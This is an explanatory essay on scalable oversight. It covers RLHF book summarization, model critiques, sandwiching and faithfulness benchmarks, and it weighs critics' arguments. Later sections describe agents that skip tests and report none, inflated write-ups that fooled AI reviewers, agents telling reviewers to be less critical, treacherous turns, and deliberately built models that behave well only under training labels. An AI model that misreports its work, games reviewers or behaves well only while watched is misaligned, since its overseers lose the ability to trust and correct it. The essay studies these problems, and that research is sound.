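Apart from the count, there is still a reason to expect failures to transfer to new tasks more reliably than rankings of methods. Over-optimization requires only a reward with systematic errors and enough training for the policy to find them, and learned rewards on any task are likely to have such errors. The ranking of two good methods can change with the tuning, the source of the preference data, the model size or the rule for reading answers, and most of these change when a developer moves to a new task. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the tasks, model sizes and measures of failure in advance,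 train every method several times on each task, and publish all the results, including cases where an expected failure did not appear.

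## Experiments with summaries that evaluators cannot easily check

A person can read a Reddit post and check its summary in about a minute. Checking a summary of a novel requires reading the novel, which took OpenAI's labelers more than 12 hours on average. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people find hard to judge. The problem matters for RLHF because training can reward any error that labelers overlook.

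Summarization is convenient for studying the problem because researchers can make summaries harder to judge just by using longer or more technical sources. Someone who has read the whole source can still tell them whether the supervision worked. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) says the company moved from posts to books because summaries of books are harder to judge.

### Summaries of summaries

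In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books, although the model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

1. A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives about 200 passages for an average book.
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, so it has some idea of the story so far.
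3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes them in at most 192 tokens.
4. The program keeps joining up to eight summaries at a time for the model to summarize, until a single summary of at most 384 tokens remains.

Two hundred passages produce about 20 summaries in the third step and about three in the next round. A labeler who judges the final summary therefore reads at most about 1,150 tokens instead of 120,000.

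A single model wrote the summaries at every level. Labelers wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries, and the model was then trained with RLHF as in the 2020 project. Training began with passages from the openings of books, then added the first summary of summaries, and later moved to the higher levels, where the model's input depends on all the summaries below.

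Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own summaries. If a passage summary named the wrong character as a murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labelers to consult the book when necessary, but GPT-3's short input limit made this difficult, and consulting the book would have complicated the labeling.

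### Results on new books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human summary, and more than 15 percent received a 5. Each model wrote three summaries per book, so 5 percent is only about six summaries. On average, the best model's summaries were clearly worse than the labelers'.

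The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because errors accumulate from one step to the next. If each of four rounds of summarizing keeps an important fact 80 percent of the time, the fact reaches the final summary 41 percent of the time ($0.8^4$).

Training on the higher levels helped surprisingly little. A model trained only on opening passages and the first summary of summaries did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this or rule out a programming error, though they found that labelers agreed less when working from less coherent summaries. Much of the success therefore came from the model applying what it learned from judgments of fairly short texts to whole books. This is good evidence that training on easy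 parts can help with a hard task, but weaker evidence that people can supervise the hard parts.

The project also tested whether human feedback beats imitation of good writers, which the 2020 experiment had left open. This time, the same trained labelers supplied both the written examples and the comparisons. On single passages, a model with six billion parameters did significantly better after training on 10,000 written examples and 10,000 comparisons than after training on 20,000 written examples. With half as much data, the two approaches did about equally well. Labelers also produced comparisons about three times as fast as written examples. Feedback therefore seems to be the better use of labelers' time once a model writes reasonably well, at least for passages that a labeler can read in a few minutes.

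### Accurate sentences that miss the point

Some failures came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model's input included only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Splitting also makes it hard to notice that a minor detail early in a mystery will matter later. A growing love or resentment may never appear in the book's summary if each sign of it is too small to include in the summary of its passage.

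Labelers most often complained that the model confused characters. They also found that many summaries listed events but left out the essence of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

A reader of OpenAI's published samples made the same complaint about the summary of *Frankenstein*. The summary recounts how a stranger creates a living being, how people close to him die, and how he pursues the creature across the world. The reader called it extremely accurate but "not what the book is about". The reader thought a person would say that Frankenstein builds a monster that terrorizes his family, and would recognize the warning about a scientist who meddles with powers beyond his control.

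The summary is less accurate than the reader thought. In it, the stranger is rescued from a sledge by Mary Shelley, the novel's author, instead of by the explorer Robert Walton. But the reader's main complaint is fair even by OpenAI's own standard, since labelers were supposed to reward summaries that described larger themes. A theme that no single passage states can disappear at the first step, and a labeler who sees only the resulting summaries cannot know it is missing.

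The model may even have known what *Frankenstein* is about. Wu and colleagues found that the original GPT-3, without seeing any of the text, answered questions about books and films in a standard test about as well as the best systems. If it also knew the moral of a novel as famous as *Frankenstein*, then the training failed to get the model to use this knowledge, which is closer to a failure of alignment than to a lack of ability.

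### Critiques written by a model

Splitting a task helps only when people can judge the parts separately. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) instead had a model point out flaws in summaries for a person to check. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, the model had to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king named Steve. It answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is the video game Minecraft.

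The model learned to write critiques by imitating human ones. In the main experiment, labelers listed every flaw they could find in summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. Labelers who saw eight critiques by the model found about 50 percent more flaws in only slightly more time. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's own summaries, while labelers without critiques found at least one in 54 percent. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

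Labelers might have found more flaws because they accepted bad critiques. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Labelers with critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, and those without found it 27 percent of the time. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error and probably not due to chance. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged every flaw that labelers reported. They considered 71 percent of the flaws reported with critiques valid, and 73 percent of those reported without. The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws, but labelers who had them still missed more than half of the planted ones.

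Saunders and colleagues then asked whether a model can explain all the flaws it can detect. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between the answers in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious critique. On summaries, the first method picked better answers, so the models had information about a summary's quality that they did not put into their critiques. The first method's advantage was about the same for small and large models.

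An evaluator who relies on critiques would not learn about such flaws. But some of the gap may come from clues other than flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the style of a labeler whose answers are often faulty, without knowing what is wrong with a particular answer. The gap also depends on the task. The model's estimates were the better guide on logic puzzles, while its critiques were better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

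The experiment is an encouraging start, but the task was not very hard. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so they could have evaluated the summaries without help. The model had also learned only by imitating human critics. Reinforcement learning might produce better critiques, but a model rewarded whenever labelers accept its critiques could also learn to criticize good summaries convincingly.

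### Sandwiching

An experiment on oversight needs a way to discover when the evaluators were wrong. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability at a task lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get the model to do the task well. They may use any tools they like, including the model, but no input from the more capable group, the experts, who judge the result only at the end.

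*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the less capable group keeps working until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then judge whether the group was right, and in the outer loop the researchers improve the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, without correction from experts, so that people could use it where no experts exist.

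For book summaries, the experts could be people who have read the book. Wu and colleagues' project came close to this design, since labelers who saw only excerpts and summaries trained the model and readers of whole books judged it. But the model was never given a whole book either, so it had little information about a new book beyond what the labelers could have known. A current model that can process an entire novel would make a better test.

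Bowman and colleagues ran an early trial on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes, too little time to read them. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter chat model however they liked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

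| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model beat both the model alone and people alone. Their lead over the model is about ten points on 100 questions, a little more than two standard errors. The test's creators estimated the figure of 90 for experts on MMLU rather than measuring it.

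The participants' methods show how someone can get reliable information from an unreliable model. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and checked them against the story. On MMLU, they asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. They also found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent things. *Frankenstein* poses a similar problem, because a quotation can rarely confirm a theme the way it can confirm an event.

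The trial left out several parts of the design. No experts took part, because the questions already had known answers. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide whether their method was working. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best of the five participants on each test, who scored 84 and 89 percent alone, because the design requires people who know less than the model. Including them would have raised the averages for people alone to about 63 and 57 percent, still well below the results with help.

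The most worrying result was the participants' overconfidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. The model sometimes persuaded people of plausible falsehoods that they did not know enough to catch. In real oversight, nobody would have an answer key to reveal these mistakes.

Researchers have since used the design for other methods. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists weak-to-strong generalization, in which a larger model learns from a small model's imperfect labels. The small model takes the place of the less capable people.

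### Readers who already know the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) made expert evaluation of book summaries cheaper by hiring 14 people who had already read, for pleasure, novels published in 2023 or 2024. Five language models summarized 26 of these books, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The work took about 11 hours per book and cost $5,200 in total, or $40 per summary.

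| Model | Faithful claims | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% |

Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful in every claim. Even the most accurate model left out something important in half of its summaries and gave too much weight to the end of the book in at least a fifth of them. Wu and colleagues' labelers had instead complained of too much attention to the beginning. These models are now several generations old, so the types of error are more informative than the rates.

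About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, for example, a mother discovers that another character has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts the thief. A reader of the book rejected this claim because the confrontation never happens. No single passage proves that, so a person or program cannot refute the claim by searching for the relevant page.

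Kim and colleagues also tested language models as judges of 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims about seven of the books. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book as input, had an F-score of 0.58 on the unfaithful claims. It would get that score, for example, by catching 40 of the 69 and wrongly rejecting 29 faithful claims. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book and 0.26 with only the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence, which were more meaningful to people who remembered the rest of the story.

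*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers consider human judgments of long summaries impossible to reproduce, partly because a book has far more acceptable summaries than a short text. Judges also need a rule for claims in a summary that a novel implies but does not state. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses instructions that count a reasonable inference from the text as faithful.

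*LongNovel* (2026) uses summaries of single chapters instead of readers of whole books. Annotators summarized 29 Chinese novels section by section, and an existing dataset supplied human summaries of English chapters. A language model condensed these into summaries of passages of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Other models then inserted errors of eight types, such as a wrong cause or an invented event. The benchmark also includes mistakes that models made naturally. *LongNovel* reports that its 600 test cases were challenging for models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

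Researchers who insert an error know what a judge should find, as with the planted flaws in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, and inserting one costs much less than paying a reader. But the condensed summaries in *LongNovel* depend on chapter summaries, as OpenAI's book summaries did. If a theme is missing from every chapter summary, the benchmark cannot count its absence as a fault. The benchmark is therefore better at testing whether a judge notices a false event than whether a judge notices that a summary has missed the book's point.

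Famous books cause another problem, because a model may summarize them from memory. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics with and without the text. The same two models, acting as judges, usually rated the summaries based on the text as more complete, but for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others, some comparisons favored the summaries written from memory. The judges saw only the summaries, so a summary could win by adding events that are not in the book. Fu and colleagues checked some samples by hand and mostly agreed with the judges. A good summary of a classic does not show that a model can read a long text, and new books stop being a safe test once they enter later models' training data.

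### The need for someone who knows the answer

These experiments go well beyond those with short summaries in one respect, because evaluators miss errors and researchers can count how many. A labeler who overlooks an error in a summary of a Reddit post has usually been careless, but with a novel or a professional exam question, a careful person can be wrong without knowing it. The same problem would arise if people supervised a system that knew more than they did.

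But the researchers could count the mistakes only because someone knew the answer, having read the book, planted the flaw or written the exam. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains why this difficulty will last. Scalable oversight is for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so they will also struggle to verify that an oversight method has worked. A method's success when experts can check the results is evidence that it would work without them, but this is still an extrapolation.

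Researchers could strengthen the extrapolation by varying how much the evaluators know. For example, they could give the same help to people who have read none, a quarter or half of a novel, and compare their judgments with those of people who have finished it. If the help works only for those who have read half, it is unlikely to work when nobody has read the book. The readers' judgments in *FABLES* provide an answer key for such a trial, although testing current models would require newer books. The trial would also need questions about what a summary leaves out, since someone could judge every claim correctly and still accept a summary that misses the point of the book.

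## Arguments about what a summarization task leaves out

Longer and more technical sources make summaries harder to check, but the model still only writes text for someone to read. Many AI systems now do much more, and critics doubt that summarization experiments can show how those systems will go wrong. The case for studying summaries anyway has four premises.

1. Developers have to train advanced AI systems toward aims that no formula captures.
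2. Writing a good summary is such an aim.
3. Practice on such tasks produces methods that developers of advanced systems will need.
4. Practice also reveals problems early, while models are too weak to do much harm.

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives a broad version of this argument. People will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than nearly everyone in nearly every field, so Cotra wants researchers to practice on the closest thing available by picking a task at which an existing model could already outperform some group of people, then getting the model to use that ability. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on a lot of medical text, but it answered questions about symptoms as a random internet user might. Cotra calls tasks without an adequate automatic score "fuzzy", and her examples include summarization, giving advice, and writing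 stories.

Hagendorff and Fabi make the narrower claim that they expect their advice on collecting human feedback to hold for other alignment problems too. They reason that people want a model to write good summaries even though they may be unable to say exactly what makes a summary good, and that the same is true of human values in general. They assume, however, that everyone who judges a summary also has the original text.

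### How well the premises hold

Advanced systems have to learn aims that no formula captures, but scoring those aims well would solve only part of the alignment problem. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses, which a computer can count without error. Cotra wrote in a draft that Go therefore poses no real alignment problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in comments that an incorruptible score solves only part of the problem. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, whether the training score rewards what people want, from inner alignment, whether the trained model pursues that aim or another that happened to earn the same score. Cotra changed the text to say that Go has no *outer* alignment problem. Experiments with summaries are also mostly about outer alignment.

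The premise that summarization has a fuzzy aim is the best supported of the four, because careful people keep disagreeing about which of two summaries is better. But Cotra also wanted the model to know more than its supervisors, and a model that summarizes a Reddit post rarely does. Cotra counts Stiennon and colleagues' project as an existing but only partial example of the work. Their model wrote better summaries than Reddit users did, but the labelers could still evaluate them.

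Work on summarization produced methods that were useful for other tasks. Cotra expected much of the benefit to come from details such as whom to hire as judges, how to train them, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. OpenAI's teams learned several of these lessons from the failure in 2019, and InstructGPT then applied much the same procedure to general instructions. Companies want useful models, though, so they might have developed the procedure anyway. Cotra guessed that without Paul Christiano, who led the 2020 project out of concern about long-term risks, a comparable paper would have appeared a year or so later.

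Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried that researchers who tried to make a model useful at a particular task would spend most of their time on engineering that taught them little about alignment. He compared this to Go, where a general approach taught researchers much more about AI than a program tailored to the game would have. He proposed trying to get GPT-3 to answer questions honestly instead. Cotra replied that this would lead researchers to correct lies that people can easily notice, rather than work on tasks where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger thought this was a good point.

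Both thought the 2020 summarization project was a good example of what they wanted. Cotra noted that the researchers had passed up easy ways to build a better product, such as collecting examples from expert writers. Leaving out those examples kept the project from becoming product development, but it also weakened the experiment, because they would have supplied the baseline it lacked.

Yudkowsky's praise was more qualified. The project found a more efficient way to shape the model's behavior from outside, which mattered because human judgments are expensive, but it did not look inside the model. He said MIRI might even pay for a proposal that looked as good if funders neglected it. But he had more hope for research into what models are thinking. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, and nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. Hubinger agreed, and called research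 on the transparency of language models the most valuable direction in standard machine learning. Cotra was also interested but doubted that existing tools would work on models whose concepts people do not share.

Saunders and colleagues found that a model could detect flaws in its summaries that its critiques didn't mention, which is a small case of the problem Yudkowsky described. Researchers could use the same summaries to test whether a transparency method can find, inside the model, the information left out of its critiques.

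Two examples give some support to the last premise, that practice reveals problems early. In 2019, models produced summaries that copied whole sentences, and in 2020, over-optimization produced strange, begging summaries. Researchers could see both problems by reading the output. Critics are more concerned about problems that reading the output would not reveal.

### Work that only looks good

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied to Cotra's essay that human feedback selects for whatever looks good to people. Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion power plant and never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The person would approve a dangerous design, and training on such approvals would reward it. Wentworth thought that any project that measures its success only by human feedback was doomed. He also thought such projects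 would produce the most impressive demonstrations, because they train their systems to impress people.

Wentworth liked sandwiching because experts not involved in the training check the result, but thought there was an 80 percent chance that no general solution exists without major conceptual progress. A business owner who knows no law usually ends up with a worse contract than one who is a legal expert, even with a good lawyer, and centuries of practice have not solved this. Cotra agreed that the difference between looking good and being good was a major problem, but thought researchers had put too little work into sandwiching to know how hard it was.

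The comparison with lawyers leaves out some tools that researchers have. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial erased their model's memory and asked it the same question again, which no client can do with a lawyer. The participants still ended up overconfident.

How much a supervisor can see makes a large difference. In AXRP's *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Emmons describes what happens when the people who give feedback observe only part of what an AI system does. RLHF then optimizes the quality they infer from what they see. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is truly best and $\pi$ the one that training produces. Emmons gives two conditions, which in symbols are

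$$E(\pi) > E(\pi^*), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$$

$E$ is how much people overestimate a policy's work on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is how good the work looks to them. The first condition, which Emmons calls inflation, is that people overestimate the trained policy's work more than the best policy's. The second is that the trained policy's work also looks better to them.

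For example, suppose one AI agent tests 100 programs, finds bugs it cannot fix in ten of them, and reports all ten. A second agent, also given 100 programs, skips the difficult tests, leaves bugs in 20 programs, and reports none. A reviewer who reads only the reports approves 90 of the first agent's programs, all of which work, and all 100 of the second's, of which only 80 work. Feedback from this reviewer would train agents to skip difficult tests.

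A labeler who compares a summary with a Reddit post has all the evidence needed to check the summary. The labeler may overlook an error or share the model's misconception, but better training and more time can prevent many such mistakes. Greater care would not help a reviewer who has only an agent's reports, because those reports do not contain the evidence. Hagendorff and Fabi assume that judges have the original text, which leaves out one of the main differences between judging a summary and judging an agent's work.

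Agents do produce misleading reports of the kind the objection describes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convinced reviewers of accomplishments that were not real. The reviewers were also AI systems, and they were occasionally fooled even when their instructions told them to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' judgments of quality sometimes correlated surprisingly poorly with actual progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their work accomplished less. These are one researcher's observations, not results from a controlled experiment, so they do not show how common the behavior is.

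Other researchers describe current models more favorably. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". The two assessments may conflict less than their titles suggest, because a model can behave well in ordinary conversation and still overstate its results on a long task it failed to finish. Writing a short summary is much more like ordinary conversation than like the long task.

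Wentworth later developed the argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and fix it. If that works for AI, Wentworth argues, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on cases where it fails. Wentworth thinks that companies will find and train away problems that are easy to notice, whether or not alignment researchers help. RLHF might make matters worse by hiding the remaining problems.

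The argument is too binary, because a method can fix some problems and hide others. Whether it helps overall depends on how many of each there are and how serious they are. Better ways of collecting feedback can also expose hidden problems. For example, OpenAI's closer checks on its labelers in 2020 would probably have revealed the copying problem of 2019. OpenAI developed those checks through its work on summaries, but they worked only because the researchers could judge the summaries themselves.

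### Good behavior only during training

A more serious worry is that a system might recognize that it is being trained and behave well only until training ends, because bad behavior would lead its developers to change it. Researchers call a later switch to harmful behavior a treacherous turn. Better judges would not prevent it, since the behavior they see during training really is good.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small language models that fail in a related way. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of the same multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 1,500 example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. Afterward, the model answered as each character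 about half the time.

The researchers next used reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. Training almost always selected Alice, a character that answers only questions labeled A. The model's accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on those labeled B. The questions were identical apart from their labels, so the model still had the ability to answer those labeled B.

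Their mathematical model shows why more training on the same task does not help. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$, and training changes only the weights. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest possible reward $r^*$ on the training task, and $\bar R$ is the mixture's current average reward, then gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R)$$

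While the average reward is below $r^*$, the more common of the two policies increases its lead over the other. Suppose half of a model's outputs come from a policy that behaves well only when writing summaries, 30 percent from one that always behaves well, and 20 percent from one that writes bad summaries. If the first two write equally good summaries, training on summaries removes the third policy and widens the first's lead over the second. Once only the first two remain, training stops changing their shares because they earn the same reward.

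Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that recognized six labels. After training on three of them, it refused to answer questions with the other three. Another version used years as labels. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it performing badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and it still performed badly on 2027 tasks after further training on 2026 tasks. A developer who regularly retrained such a model on recent tasks would always find that it performed badly on the next year's tasks.

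The researchers deliberately built these flaws into the models and do not expect natural failures to resemble them closely. The experiments show that a model can do well in training and behave badly elsewhere, but not that ordinary training produces such models. The experiments also do not require dangerous capabilities, so a similar one could train a model on summarization and test it on anything else.

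Cotra had anticipated the objection about treacherous turns and offered several answers. One was that little other research tackled the problem directly, and that research seemed less practical and could employ fewer people. This is a reason to prefer summarization work to the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed, and Cotra acknowledges that someone could consider all of these approaches doomed. Another answer was that treachery is only part of the risk. Ordinary failures to specify what people want could also do great damage, and experiments with human feedback address those failures more directly.

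Cotra's most important answer was that small cases of treachery will probably come before large ones, so researchers could look for tasks where small cases are likely and study them there. In such tasks, a model must be able to gain something by behaving differently when nobody is checking. Summarizing a Reddit post offers almost nothing to gain, so the answer supports work on human feedback in general better than it supports further work on short summaries.

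Yudkowsky thought that transparency tools might keep giving warnings after observing behavior no longer did, because a system could learn to manipulate people through its actions before it learned to hide its thoughts from the tools. But Cotra was wary of using the tools to select models during training, because the models that survive might be ones that merely look good when inspected with them. ROUGE failed in much the same way when researchers used it as a target instead of a measurement. Hubinger considered the risk manageable because the training process, unlike a model that is already deceptive, is too simple to try to fool a good overseer.

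Cotra also expected that if less capable people can use a method to supervise a model slightly below the best human experts, the method would probably still work on a model slightly above them. Yudkowsky answered that researchers would first have to list what had stayed constant in their experiments. The model might have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, the training might have applied little optimization, and the test conditions might have matched those in training. A far more capable system could change all of these at once. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* similarly warns that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. They were not superhuman at summarizing demanding material in the spring of 2026, when raters still preferred careful human summaries to those by leading models.

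### What a better summary task could include

One-shot summarization, in which a model summarizes a given text once, lacks several features of AI agents' work. Researchers could add some of these features to summarization tasks.

Conflicting values are the easiest missing element to add to a summarization experiment. Researchers could use articles about political disputes and recruit judges from every side. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest telling labelers that a summary should give each group about the same share of space as the original does. That rule would fail if the original were one-sided, and choosing a better rule is part of the problem of handling conflicting values.

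Critics disagree about how much this gap matters. According to a later review of Cotra's essay, people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, so practice on it would miss the harder question of what AI systems should value when people disagree. A commenter had raised a similar problem with sandwiching, asking what should happen if the less capable group opposes abortion and the experts support abortion rights. Wentworth replied that such disagreements were not very important for safety, because a system aligned with one randomly chosen person would probably avoid nearly all of the extinction risk. Wentworth added that the values most likely to be missing are those so obvious that nobody states them. If Wentworth is right, summaries of political disputes would test fairness more than protection against catastrophe.

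Long tasks are harder to imitate with summarization. OpenAI's system for summarizing books took many steps, but a program fixed their order. An agent chooses its next step, so an early mistake can misdirect all its later work. Researchers could imitate this more closely by giving a model a whole archive and letting it choose which documents to open, when to take notes and when to stop. They could then check whether it discloses that it skipped relevant documents.

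Such a task could also involve several agents, with one model assigning parts of the archive to others, combining their summaries and asking another model to review the result. According to Redwood Research, AI systems that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to much less critical reviews. An experiment could measure this by planting errors in the summaries and comparing how many a reviewer finds with instructions from the model and with instructions from the researchers.

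The most useful change would be to give the model a strong incentive to mislead its readers. A model could attempt a difficult programming task and then summarize its work, with a reward based on approval from readers who see only the summary. A second group of readers would check the summary against a complete record of what the model did. The difference between the two groups' ratings would directly measure how much the summary inflates the work. Researchers could then test whether critiques, cross-examination or transparency tools reduce the difference.

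This would still be a summarization experiment, and the faithfulness metrics and error annotation developed for news summaries could help score it. But unlike in TL;DR, the model would have a stake in what the summary contains, and the reader would lack the source. Both conditions also hold when a developer relies on an agent's report.

No summary task can include actions with consequences of their own. People can throw away a bad summary before it affects anything, but they may be unable to undo what an agent has done once it deletes a company's records or sends a payment. Researchers can give a model real or simulated tools and ask for a summary afterwards, but the dangerous part of that experiment is the tool use. Whether a model stops before an irreversible step is a separate question from whether it later describes the step accurately.

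### Weak evidence and no evidence

Because of these gaps, good results on summaries cannot establish that a system is safe. The gaps do not show that the results tell us nothing, though some critics' language suggests that conclusion.

Suppose a training method has an even chance of being safe for use in agents. Suppose also that a safe method would pass a test on summaries 99 percent of the time, while an unsafe one would pass 90 percent of the time, because most of its failures cannot occur in a summary. If the method passes, the probability that it is safe rises only from 50 to 52 percent:

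$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.52$$

If it fails, the probability drops to 9 percent. The test is quite useful for rejecting bad methods, but passing it provides almost no reassurance. A method that produces misleading summaries even when the reader has the source is unlikely to produce honest reports when the reader doesn't have it.

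The figures are invented, and a better task would change them. If an unsafe method passed the test on self-written reports only 40 percent of the time, a pass would raise the probability of safety from 50 to 71 percent. But this calculation assumes that an unsafe model sometimes fails. A model that recognizes the test, and is able and willing to behave well during it, would pass as often as a safe one, so for that kind of failure a pass would leave the estimate at 50 percent.
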